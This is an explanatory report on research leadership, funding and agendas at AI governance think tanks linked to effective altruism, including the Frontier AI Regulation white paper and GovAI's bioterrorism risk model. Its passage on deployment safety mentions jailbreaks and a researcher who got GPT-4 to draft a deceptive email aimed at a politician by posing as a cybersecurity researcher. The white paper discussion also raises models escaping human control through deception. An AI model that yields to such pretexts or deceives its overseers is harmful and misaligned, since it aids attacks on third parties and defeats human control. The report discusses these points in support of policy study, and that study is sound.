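# Research directors at AI governance organizations linked to effective altruism

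## The organizations and their research posts

AI governance is the work of steering how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, company policies, technical standards and agreements between states. Over the past decade a handful of think tanks have specialised in the most capable systems. Several have roots in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find how to do the most good, and that counts risks from advanced AI among its priorities. Many effective altruists came to AI through longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. On that view, a catastrophe that crippled civilisation would harm every later generation as well as the present one.

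Four of these think tanks are the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR). At each, a director of research usually decides which questions are worth researchers' time, though the person in that role may have a different title, and some directors oversee only one team.

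All four organizations draw on the same few donors. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and it developed alongside effective altruism. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Effective Altruism Funds takes its name from the movement, and Longview Philanthropy advises large donors who share the movement's concerns.

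### Four think tanks and their money

GovAI is the oldest. It succeeded a Yale research group that dated from 2016 and an Oxford programme from 2017, and GovAI says Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded it in 2018. It was first based at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues studied threats to humanity's survival. GovAI left the university in 2021, and in the years that followed, Effective Ventures, the charity that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, listed it among its projects. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes 2025 as its "first full year as an independent organization". GovAI moved from Oxford to central London in April 2025 and planned a Washington office for 2026. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice the previous year's total, and ended the year with 40 full-time staff, including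 visiting researchers. Its named funders are Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview, along with smaller donors who give through online platforms.

Rethink Priorities launched the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in 2023, with Peter Wildeford as a co-founder. Wildeford and Marcus Davis had founded Rethink Priorities in 2018 because, as Davis recalls, too few groups were doing the comparative analysis that donors need. As of April 2026, Rethink Priorities was still the institute's fiscal sponsor, which means it handled the institute's money and administration without taking over its work. IAPS is accountable to Rethink Priorities' board, according to its *Governance* page. Staff work remotely from many countries, with a preference for Washington and the San Francisco Bay Area. Open Philanthropy gave $2.9 million at the start of 2024 and another $828,049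 that April (Open Philanthropy, 2024). A grant of $11.5 million over two years followed in 2025, according to the copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* entry. Tallinn's money added up to $572,000 in the same year, including $300,000 in matching funding, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*.

LawAI started as the Legal Priorities Project, set up to work out which areas of legal research would do the most good. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* traces the organization to Harvard Law School in 2019, where Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez launched the project with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund. The project looked at pandemic preparedness and the design of institutions, among other subjects, before settling on AI alone. LawAI now has three teams and two main hubs, in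 Washington and Cambridge, England. By July 2022 the project had received nearly $1.2 million from the Future Fund, the short-lived foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and smaller sums from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effective Altruism Funds, according to a version of EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* entry. Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, a summary of US tax filings, puts the grants LawAI received from 2021 to 2024 at $5.5 million, of which $5 million came through National Philanthropic Trust. That charity passes on other people's gifts, so the filings do not show who gave the money.

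CLTR works in Westminster and advises mainly the UK government on AI, biosecurity and how governments manage extreme risks. Its founders are Angus Mercer, a lawyer and former head of external affairs at the UK's Department for International Development, and Sophie Dannreuther. It was first called Alpenglow and was receiving grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by 2021. According to an EA Forum entry, that fund had given over $2.8 million by June 2022, and Effective Altruism Funds had given $100,000. Open Philanthropy later recommended £4 million over three years and offered to match other donations up to a further £3 million. CLTR's *Our Team* page listed eleven people in 2024.

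### How close the ties are

The clearest links to effective altruism are in how the organizations began. EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* entry traces the idea for the Legal Priorities Project to an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School, two years before the project formally started in 2020. LawAI's history mentions the law school but not the group. IAPS is linked just as directly, since it came out of Rethink Priorities, a research organization of the movement. GovAI began in academia and is linked to the movement through the Future of Humanity Institute and Effective Ventures. CLTR's documented tie is mostly financial.

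Careers also connect the four. GovAI's chief of staff, Georg Arndt, used to manage projects at the Future of Humanity Institute. Toby Ord, a co-founder of the effective altruist pledge group Giving What We Can, was on GovAI's board at the time of its 2025 report but is not on the current list of directors. Ord, Mercer and GovAI's Markus Anderljung co-wrote a report on extreme risks that appears on the *Angus Mercer* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Hamish Hobbs, who now directs AI policy at CLTR, was previously an adviser at Longview and a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, according to his OECD profile.

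None of this proves that a given researcher is an effective altruist, and none of the four presents itself as an effective altruist organization. CLTR and IAPS each call themselves non-partisan. LawAI's vocabulary has changed. An early description of the Legal Priorities Project used plainly longtermist language, such as mitigating existential risk and "the flourishing of future generations". LawAI now gives its mission as promoting security, welfare and the rule of law. The change may reflect a narrower purpose or just more tactful wording for a wider audience, and the published record doesn't settle which.

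Effective altruists founded IAPS and still largely fund it, but it has recruited leaders who mostly made their careers in government rather than in the movement. Its executive director, Jenny Marron, came from the White House National Security Council and the State Department, according to IAPS's 2025 announcement, *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*. The people who run its security and compute teams have backgrounds in the National Security Council, the US Senate and the UK Treasury.

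### The dispute over influence

Critics argue that these donors' money has given them too much influence over AI policy. The best-known example is Brendan Bordelon's October 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It was mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service rather than any of the four think tanks. Horizon used Open Philanthropy's money to pay AI fellows who worked in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics in the article complained that speculation about future catastrophe was distracting from existing harms, such as biased systems. They also feared that strict licensing of advanced AI would protect the leading companies from competitors, and noted that people around Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. That December, Bordelon reported that the RAND Corporation, which had received more than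 $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

Horizon said that its fellows work for their host offices and that it gives them no policy line to follow. In the same month, Bordelon reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were also backing AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. This weakens the idea that effective altruists were mounting a unique takeover, though it does little to ease the worry about private money in public offices.

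The think tanks have their own safeguards. IAPS refuses money from for-profit organizations and from anyone else whose funding might compromise its independence. LawAI works with people of all parties and affiliates with none. CLTR described itself as independent in the same statement that thanked Open Philanthropy for its grant. Refusing corporate money is a fair answer to the charge of serving AI companies, but it does much less to reduce dependence on one philanthropic funder. At IAPS that dependence has grown since Politico's article, with Open Philanthropy's grants totaling about $3.7 million in 2024 and $11.5 million in 2025. The large grants to IAPS and CLTR were for general support, which lets the staff choose their topics but means that a refusal to renew would threaten the whole organization rather than one project.

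GovAI also has influence through people who have moved from it into senior posts in government and industry. According to its *Team* page, Jade Leung, who helped to found and lead GovAI, is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Dafoe is a senior director at Google DeepMind. GovAI treats such moves as a success, because supplying expertise to governments and companies is half of its stated mission. A critic can see the same moves as evidence of a closed circle. A list of jobs can't settle whether these people bring knowledge that institutions lacked or shared priorities that nobody voted for.

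### Who leads research now

The table is current as of late 2026. The titles come from the organizations' own pages, except Hobbs's, which comes from GovAI's list of affiliates.

| Organization | Person | Title | What the post covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | John Halstead | Director of Research | GovAI's research |
| IAPS | Zoe Williams | Managing Director | All three research teams, planning and daily operations |
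| IAPS | Brianna Rosen | Research Director | The Frontier Security team's work |
| IAPS | Amanda El-Dakhakhni | Director | Compute governance and external affairs |
| IAPS | Diego Duchi | Associate Director, Compute Policy | Compute governance |
| LawAI | Cullen O'Keefe | Managing Director of Research | LawAI's research, and the Legal Frontiers team |
| LawAI | Mackenzie Arnold | Director of US Policy | US law and policy |
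| CLTR | Hamish Hobbs | Director of AI Policy | AI policy |

Halstead took over in 2026 from Anderljung, who had been Director of Policy and Research and is now Principal Researcher. GovAI also lists five research managers: Verena Heusser, Michael Bennett, Nicole Wong, Aquila Hassan and Will Taylor.

IAPS divides its work among three teams, which cover frontier security, compute governance (compute being the chips and data centres that train and run AI models), and international strategy and China. Williams oversees all three, according to IAPS's *Zoe Williams* page, and used to lead the security team. IAPS's *Brianna Rosen* page says that Rosen leads work on cyber autonomy, defence partnerships and national preparedness, and its *Nick Yap* page lists Yap as the team's deputy director. El-Dakhakhni and Duchi jointly direct compute work, and IAPS's *Compute Policy* page lists Onni Aarne as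 research lead under them. Renan Araujo led the international team as a research manager before becoming Director of Programs. Wildeford, as Chief Strategy Officer, still guides the institute's long-term research priorities, so no one at IAPS has quite the same job as Halstead at GovAI.

LawAI's history page calls O'Keefe Director of Research, while its *Cullen O'Keefe* page gives the fuller title in the table and adds that he runs Legal Frontiers, the team for foundational legal ideas. CLTR appears to have no director of research, and Hobbs's post is the nearest equivalent. In 2024 CLTR had heads of policy for AI, biosecurity and risk management, which suits an organization that mainly produces advice for government.

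### What the titles mean

A research manager at GovAI mostly looks after people. According to GovAI's early 2026 job description, *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, each manager is responsible for about 15 of the roughly 45 fellows in each London cohort. Fellows come for three months and carry out a project of their choice. The manager meets each of them weekly, holds them to goals and a timetable, and helps them look for their next job. A separate supervisor is primarily responsible for feedback on the work itself, and research experience is welcome but not required for managers. Managers also grade applications, interview candidates and recruit the supervisors. Since GovAI accepts only 0.5% of applicants, this gives managers some influence over who enters the field, though they have little influence on its conclusions.

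Not all five managers necessarily do this job. Heusser joined GovAI in 2025 to work on the UK programmes, which fits the description well. GovAI promoted Hassan to research manager while building up a research management team that also includes a senior editor.

IAPS has used the title for something closer to a department head. In July 2025 it advertised for a "Senior Research Manager or Director of Research" to run Frontier Security, which then had the equivalent of six full-time staff. Under either title, the successful candidate would hire and appraise researchers, review their reports, guide the choice of projects, raise money and represent the team publicly in Washington. IAPS asked for at least six years' relevant experience and some experience of managing a team, but said that these were not hard requirements. The salary range for both titles was $111,000 to $220,000, though IAPS expected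 a director to have more experience and to offer more in ideas, strategy or outside contacts. Rosen's present post looks like the senior version of this job.

A director of research at IAPS may be responsible for one team, while at GovAI the title means the head of research for the organization. GovAI also has team leaders, but it doesn't call them directors or managers. Freund, who helped start the Legal Priorities Project, leads GovAI's risk management team as a Senior Research Fellow.

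Related organizations have similar posts. Malcolm Murray is Head of Research at SaferAI, a Paris non-profit that works on AI risk management. Lewis Hammond is Research Director at the Cooperative AI Foundation, a $15 million foundation that grew out of GovAI research on how AI systems and people might cooperate. Murray and Hammond are both GovAI affiliates.

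## 2016 to 2024: from long-term research agendas to rules for frontier AI

### Dafoe's 2018 agenda

In the first agenda, *AI Governance*, GovAI's founder Dafoe (2018) complained that government and company leaders were asking for advice about AI while scholars gave the subject almost no attention. He had a draft by July 2017 and released the full version in August 2018. He wrote most of the text and thanked dozens of people for comments and ideas, including Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, Jaan Tallinn, Cullen O'Keefe and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

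Dafoe divided the field into three parts. "Technical landscape" covered what AI could do, how quickly it was improving and how hard it would be to make safe. "AI politics" covered the interests and conflicts of governments, companies and the public, from unemployment and surveillance at home to arms races abroad. "AI ideal governance" covered the values and institutions that people would choose if they could design the move to advanced AI from scratch.

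Many of Dafoe's questions follow from one imagined case, in which an AI lab realises that, with a big push, it could reach superhuman ability in areas such as persuasion, cyber operations or AI research within 6 to 24 months. He asked which abilities would come first, how the lab could build such a system safely, and what would keep companies and countries from racing each other for a short-lived advantage. In the announcement of a talk at Stanford's CISAC, *Governing the AI Revolution*, he also asked political science questions, such as who the relevant actors are, what they want and how they could avoid an arms race. He thought solutions were needed by "an unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline".

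The agenda focuses on four possible catastrophes. Rulers could use lie detection, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance to make a dictatorship almost impossible to overthrow. AI could lead a great power to start a preventive war, or speed up a crisis until leaders lost control of it. Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals didn't match human values. Dafoe thought this danger would be much greater if developers were racing each other. Even without any of these, constant competition could force people to give up what they valued to keep up.

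Dafoe did not claim that such outcomes were likely. He wrote about risks rather than opportunities partly because risks often need earlier attention and markets are less likely to deal with them. He chose extreme risks over moderate ones because his readers cared most about extreme stakes, "such as many in the Effective Altruism community". That reason would not persuade a sceptic to make the same choice. For evidence on timing, he relied on a survey of AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would outperform humans at every task was roughly 10% within a decade and 25% within two. He warned that these researchers had no proven skill at forecasting.

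He also declined to say which questions mattered most, arguing that the field needed a vast range of work and that researchers should specialise in what suited them. This made the agenda a good introduction for newcomers but not much help to a research director deciding what a few staff should work on.

### The Legal Priorities Project's wider agenda

The Legal Priorities Project, LawAI's forerunner, focused on choosing which subjects to research. In an agenda announced in January 2021, Winter, Jonas Schuett (who now uses the name Jonas Freund) and eight colleagues argued that legal scholars should compare problems by how much good could come from researching them, and that hardly anyone was doing so. The colleagues included O'Keefe, Eric Martínez and Renan Araújo; Araújo later joined IAPS.

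Winter and colleagues started by asking what lawyers could do to protect future people and animals, which led to a much more varied list of subjects than that of Dafoe, who had started with a technology and asked what institutions it would need. AI was only one of their four main subjects, alongside synthetic biology, the design of institutions, and research into how to set research priorities. They also proposed further work on space governance and animal law. They noted that very few people worked on animal law from a longtermist point of view, or on longtermism with other species in mind, and thought it was a mistake to separate the two.

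LawAI has since dropped everything on that list except AI. The method in the 2021 agenda allowed for this, since comparing causes may lead to the conclusion that one deserves all the effort. GovAI's *Webinar* still listed O'Keefe as an adviser to the "Legal Priorities Project" in the summer of 2023, so the group changed its name after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. By then governments were drafting rules for AI and needed legal advice on them. The timing suggests that this demand was probably the main reason the group narrowed its focus.

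### GovAI under Garfinkel

Dafoe moved to DeepMind, where he headed a team on long-term AI strategy and governance. When GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit after leaving Oxford, he stayed on as president, in an advisory role, and Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the original Yale group, became acting director. GovAI had no director of research at that point. Instead, Joslyn Barnhart led work on applied research, Anton Korinek on the economics of AI, Robert Trager on strategic modelling and Markus Anderljung on policy. By the summer of 2023, Garfinkel was director and Emma Bluemke was research manager.

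Garfinkel is an unusual person to lead such an organization because he had publicly criticized some of the field's founding arguments. In a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he examined the classic case for AI catastrophe, which Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had done the most to develop. In that scenario, a machine rapidly becomes far more capable than people, has goals that conflict with theirs and can't be stopped.

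He doubted that the change would be so abrupt. If AI improves gradually, people should see smaller failures first and have time to correct them. He also gave little weight to the argument that most goals a machine could have would be dangerous, because engineers don't pick goals at random. He questioned the habit of treating a system's abilities and goals separately. Training shapes both together, so developers may struggle to make a system very useful without also getting its behaviour roughly right.

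Despite his doubts about the classic story of AI risk, Garfinkel still thought AI's risks deserved more research than they were getting, since such an important technology could do lasting harm in ways that story leaves out. Because he considered the work worthwhile even while he held those doubts, his years in charge of GovAI don't show whether he has revised them.

### From strategy to policy at Rethink Priorities

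Four years after Dafoe's agenda, researchers in the field still didn't know which goals to pursue, so Rethink Priorities surveyed them. Michael Aird and Max Räuker (posting as MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) reported in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* that in October and November 2022 their team wrote to 229 people they believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance and received 107 replies.

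For the survey, which Open Philanthropy commissioned, Aird and Räuker asked respondents how they would feel about funding for each of 53 "intermediate goals", meaning aims more specific than "reduce the risk from AI" but broader than a single project. They also asked what overall plan respondents had for getting humanity safely through the arrival of very powerful AI, when respondents expected such AI, and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. Aird and Räuker chose people already involved in longtermist AI governance, so the answers could only show insiders' views.

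Those insiders' points of agreement never became part of the public debate. Aird and Räuker left the findings out of their post and put them in an online folder, restricting how readers could share them. At first people had to ask for access, though Aird says he approved every request. In July 2023 he opened the folder to anyone with the link. By then the survey was becoming outdated, and in a comment on *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, the team regretted having done it before ChatGPT, which had changed what governments were willing to consider.

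GovAI ran a different survey and published its results in full. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices that leading AI companies might adopt. Most respondents supported every practice but one. Support was very strong for assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders audit models. These results are weaker evidence for new laws than they seem, because endorsing a good practice is easier than agreeing on who should enforce it.

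The Rethink Priorities team was already shifting its work from broad strategy towards decisions that policymakers were about to make. In June, Aird (2023) explained in *RP's AI Governance and Strategy Team* that events were overtaking long strategic studies and that governments had become more interested than the team had expected. His 11 staff now worked in four small groups, on compute, China, US regulation and the practices of AI companies, and aimed for short reports and quick briefings. Zoe Williams, now managing director of IAPS, was a research manager in the group that studied companies.

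Podchaser, a podcast directory, lists Aird and Amanda El-Dakhakhni as the team's joint leaders. IAPS grew out of this team, and Longview Philanthropy's page on Aird lists him as a co-founder of the institute. He later became an associate director at a RAND centre on AI and security and now runs Longview's AI grantmaking, while El-Dakhakhni stayed at IAPS.

### The case for regulating frontier AI

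Anderljung noticed the same change at GovAI. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism, that his work used to mean considering every action a government might take. Increasingly, he said, a government or company had already decided to do X, and he had to work out "What's a good version of X?"

Anderljung studied the history and philosophy of science at Cambridge, served as GovAI's deputy director and spent much of 2022 on loan to the UK Cabinet Office, advising on how Britain should regulate AI. In *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team*, he introduced a team of three that he led, with Schuett working on how AI companies are run and Lennart Heim on compute.

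The best-known product of this period is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), a white paper with 24 authors published in July. It argued that companies' own promises would not be enough and that governments would have to regulate the most capable models, though not every author endorsed every claim. Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek, Jade Leung, O'Keefe and Jess Whittlestone led the work. GovAI has listed all six as staff or affiliates at some point, but when the paper came out Leung and O'Keefe worked at OpenAI, Barnhart at Google DeepMind and Whittlestone at CLTR.

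"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks or escaping human control through deception. The paper did not consider the models of 2023 capable of such things, but called it prudent to assume that the next generation might be. It suggested training computation as a rough test, with 10^26 operations as a possible threshold, and acknowledged that its definition was too vague to put into law.

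Their argument rests on three problems, one of which they call the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's general performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add data and compute, but particular skills, such as arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, can appear suddenly. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute this. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything it might do, and users keep finding new abilities after its release. For example, telling a model to reason step by step turned out to improve its answers to many problems.

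The deployment safety problem is that developers can't reliably make a model behave as they intend. Users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The same request can also be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. Anderljung described in his interview how a colleague told GPT-4 that he was a cybersecurity researcher and got it to suggest a deceptive email aimed at a particular politician.

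Dangerous abilities can also spread quickly, which the paper calls the proliferation problem. A leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 but was far cheaper to run, so many more people could misuse one than build one. That February, Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted its weights, the numbers that make it work, on public websites. Stanford researchers then used LLaMA to build an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. Thieves could also steal a model before its release.

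The three problems are worse in combination. A company might release a model without knowing that it could help someone design a weapon. Its safeguards wouldn't cover that ability, and copies of the model might have spread widely before anyone discovered the ability. Most existing and proposed rules governed the use of AI in sensitive settings such as policing. Anderljung and colleagues thought these rules were valuable but would probably miss some of the gravest risks, so they wanted regulation to begin while a model was still in development.

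They proposed that governments and outside experts set safety standards, that developers report to regulators on the models they were building, and that someone have the power to enforce the standards. At a minimum, a developer would test each model for dangerous abilities and for how well people could control it, and let independent experts examine it. The developer would use the results to decide whether and how to release the model, then keep watching for new risks and repeat the assessment if it found any.

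The white paper leaves several options open for enforcement, from a regulator that punishes violations to a system of licences. Anderljung was more confident than some of his co-authors that licensing was right. He told 80,000 Hours that he would require a licence to be a frontier developer, another to release each frontier model, and perhaps one for each training run. He compared this to the approval a new aircraft needs before it carries passengers.

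He was less sure about timing, because rules written too early might lock in poor tests. He would have accepted such a regime immediately, but if it were guaranteed either then or a year later, he leaned slightly towards waiting. *From Principles to Rules*, a 2024 paper on the same subject, offers a way around this problem by recommending that regulators start with broad principles and close supervision, then add detailed rules as they learn more.

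### Howard's objection and Anderljung's answers

Anderljung and Leung had let a critic, Jeremy Howard, read drafts of the white paper to look for flaws before it came out. Howard was a founding researcher at the AI education group fast.ai, and his response grew into an attack on the whole approach. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that regulating the development of models could produce the disaster its supporters feared.

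He reasoned that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore deny most people access to the model itself and let them use only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. The few who have full access can do far more with it, including building the next model faster. If AI becomes enormously powerful, they might become more powerful than any state. Others with money or ambition would then try to train a rival model, steal one or take over the companies and agencies in charge. He argued that licensing would make this worse, because a small board would decide who could build the most important technology in the world.

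Howard instead wanted governments to regulate how people use AI. Governments could hold users liable for harm, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect places such as laboratories directly. He also wanted powerful models to be open, so that many more people could find and counter threats. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton shared part of his worry. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they described the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

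That summer GovAI invited Howard to debate the white paper with Anderljung, O'Keefe and Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face. Anderljung also discussed regulatory capture with 80,000 Hours, though without mentioning Howard. He thought the danger was real but "a bit overblown". He said regulators could reduce it by bringing in outside groups and imposing a waiting period on staff who move between the regulator and the companies. Courts could also share the work of regulation by making developers pay for harm. He believed the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for regulation because they were sincerely worried.

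Most of this doesn't address Howard's main point, which is that even a perfectly honest regulator would leave a few companies with full access to models that nobody else could have. Anderljung comes closest to answering this when he says he wanted such a gap for a time, so that society could use the most advanced models to prepare defences before the same abilities became widely available a generation or two later. Howard sees the gap itself as the danger. The concern was familiar at GovAI, since Dafoe had warned in his 2018 agenda of a market dominated by a few companies and of power shifting to elites, but the white paper gives it very little space.

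Howard's case is weakest where he says that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Testing can be harmful, as Anderljung pointed out, for instance if researchers try out a cyberattack on a real company. Howard also says that models are easy to steal and copy, which is a good reason to care about what a company builds before it releases anything. But easy theft also means that licensing may not contain a dangerous model for long.

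They also disagreed about enforcement. Anderljung suggested that cloud companies check whether customers who buy very large amounts of compute have a licence, and he accepted that falling costs would make this harder. In his reply to the white paper, Howard argued that people could pool gaming computers over the internet, and that only global surveillance and the bombing of data centres would secure compliance. Howard went too far, because a rule that binds the few companies able to build the best models could reduce the risk considerably without reaching every home computer. The reduction would shrink each year as training became cheaper.

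### What became law

Some of the white paper's proposals had become law by 2026. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Anderljung, by then GovAI's director of policy and research, helped work out the details of these rules as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for such models, according to GovAI's page *Markus Anderljung*.

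In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The same figure appears in the white paper, though this doesn't prove that officials took it from there. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Neither the order nor the AI Act required developers to obtain a licence before training or releasing a model, a requirement that Anderljung had favoured and Howard had feared most.

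## 2025 and 2026 at GovAI: estimating the harm that AI misuse could do

### A new director of research

Halstead took over from Anderljung as head of research between January and November 2026. GovAI does not seem to have announced the change, and neither the exact date nor the reason is public.

Halstead has an Oxford doctorate in political philosophy. According to GovAI, he previously worked for a television company, the Forethought Foundation and Founders Pledge. The last two have close ties to effective altruism. The Forethought Foundation supported academic research on longtermism, and Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who have promised part of their wealth to charity. He joined GovAI as a research scholar, a one-year visiting post, and became a research fellow in 2025. He then took over the threat modelling team from Luca Righetti, who had started it that year.

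Threat modelling means working out who could use an AI system to cause harm, broadly how they could do it, how likely that is and how much damage would follow. Righetti previously worked on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, GovAI's funder. GovAI said the handover was because he was moving to "more hands-on biosecurity work", and he is no longer on its staff list.

Anderljung has written mostly about regulation and how AI companies should manage risk, while Halstead has worked at GovAI on quantifying harm. GovAI was already interested in quantifying harm before the promotion. Anderljung was in charge when GovAI set up the threat modelling team, and he helped edit its first major report.

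### Teams and priorities

Ben Garfinkel, the executive director, sets GovAI's overall direction. GovAI divides its research into workstreams, and in 2025 it had six: risk management, threat modelling, US policy, the economics of AI, the design of regulation, and the governance of AI agents. Jonas Freund led a team on risk management, and Righetti led one on threat modelling. The research staff grew from 11 to 17 that year.

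Freund's team studies safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies state which model capabilities would be too dangerous without added safeguards. In 2025 it worked out how outsiders could check whether a company follows its framework. For 2026 it planned to focus on how companies can comply with new laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anderljung had helped to draft the EU's code of practice.

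Much of GovAI's other work in 2025 had little to do with catastrophe. Sam Manning and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which AI tools raised productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the legal tasks they tested. Amelia Michael compared the cost of a large data centre in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates and found little difference, which suggests that American companies have other reasons for building in the Emirates. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed shared systems for keeping AI agents accountable, such as protocols that tie an agent to the person using it.

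GovAI planned to expand its work on risk management, threat modelling, US policy and economics in 2026. It also wanted to start work on how society can withstand harm from AI, how states use AI (including for war), what happens when AI automates AI research, and how AI could speed up innovation and growth. Introducing these plans, Garfinkel asked how to get valuable AI built quickly and adopted widely, as well as how to protect the public. GovAI had deliberately put risks before opportunities in its first agenda, in 2018.

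The plans aren't binding. GovAI warns that researchers' priorities "may substantially shift" during the year, and it gives research scholars in particular a good deal of freedom. But the threat modelling team has kept fairly close to its list. It promised studies of cybercrime, computer worms and attacks on the electrical grid, and by July 2026 it had published on all three.

### The risk from a lone bioterrorist

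AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but the scores don't measure how many people might die. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tried to use test results to estimate deaths. He considered only an individual or a very small group engineering a virus to start an epidemic, and left out states, larger organizations and other kinds of weapon.

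His model multiplies six numbers:

- how many people have the relevant education and enough money
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share of those would also get past law enforcement and other practical obstacles
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, meaning at least 10,000 deaths
- how many people an epidemic would kill

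Righetti then supposed that AI had passed two tests. In one, a controlled trial, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. In the other, graduates draw up attack plans with AI's help, and judges chosen by the US national security community rate the plans satisfactory. He assumed no new safeguards because he wanted to know what safeguards would be worth.

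| Righetti's estimates | Baseline | If AI passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs who could make a virus (of 150,000) | 20% | 40% |
| Science and engineering graduates who could (of 20 million) | 1% | 11% |
| Other people who could (of 200 million) | 0.1% | 1% |
| People who could also get past the practical obstacles | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% |
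| Deaths a year, averaged over good and bad years | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The model is simple enough to check by hand. At the baseline, about 20,000 PhD holders could get past every obstacle, and Righetti guessed that each had a 0.3 in a million chance of trying in a given year. Together they create a 0.6% chance of an attack each year. The two larger groups are much less likely to try and add about 0.2 percentage points. Righetti put the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at 20%, so the chance of an epidemic is roughly 0.16% a year, close to his published figure.

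The same calculation for the AI case gives a yearly chance of about 1.1%, with most of the risk now coming from graduates rather than PhD holders. Part of the increase comes from Righetti's guess that graduates and others would be twice as willing to try if AI made success more likely. Without that assumption, the yearly chance would be about 0.7%. The test of attack plans adds nothing to the result, because he assumed that better planning would roughly cancel out the lower ability of the extra people who got that far.

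Righetti's main estimate is that AI would cause 12,000 more deaths a year, a loss of about $100 billion at the US government's value of $8.75 million per life. Dividing those deaths by the increase in yearly risk implies that an epidemic would kill 1.3 to 1.4 million people, but Righetti's stated figure is 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Using 2.5 million would give about 22,000 extra deaths a year.

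The most likely explanation is that he mixed two kinds of average, the mean and the median. A few enormous epidemics pull the mean far above the median. A lognormal curve (a common shape for skewed data) with Righetti's range has a mean of about 2.7 million deaths but a median of 1 million. His yearly totals appear to be medians from simulations. If so, 12,000 is too low for a government that cares about mean losses, even on his own assumptions.

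Good data exist for the inputs on how many people have degrees and how deadly natural pandemics have been, but Righetti rated the evidence as low for those on laboratory success, willingness to attack and the chance that an attack would spread. To estimate how long would-be attackers persist before giving up, he used terrorist case studies and a survey, then compared the results with how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He withheld some of his reasoning about how an attack might spread because it could help an attacker, which is sensible but means readers can't check the 20% figure.

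Eleven people reviewed the model in spring 2025. Six were experts in fields such as biosecurity and terrorism, and five were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. The group's median estimate was that AI would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6%, and yearly deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. The range for the 8,000 figure was 550 to 250,000, and on some inputs individual reviewers' ranges didn't overlap.

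Righetti concluded that the reviewers' medians mostly matched his own. That is fair for the size of the risk but less so for how much AI adds, since the six experts' median rose from 5,000 deaths a year to 7,000, far less than his did. All 11 reviewers had read his draft before answering, which probably pulled their answers towards his. He was open about this. For several inputs he also drew on a larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), whose 46 experts and 22 superforecasters answered without seeing his estimates.

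Righetti himself thinks a risk of this size "demands action, but not overreaction". He noted that even tens of thousands of deaths a year would have to compete for attention with natural pandemics and other public health problems. He favoured targeted measures, such as removing dangerous material from training data and controlling who can use certain abilities, and compared them to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars.

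### Computer worms and other cyberattacks

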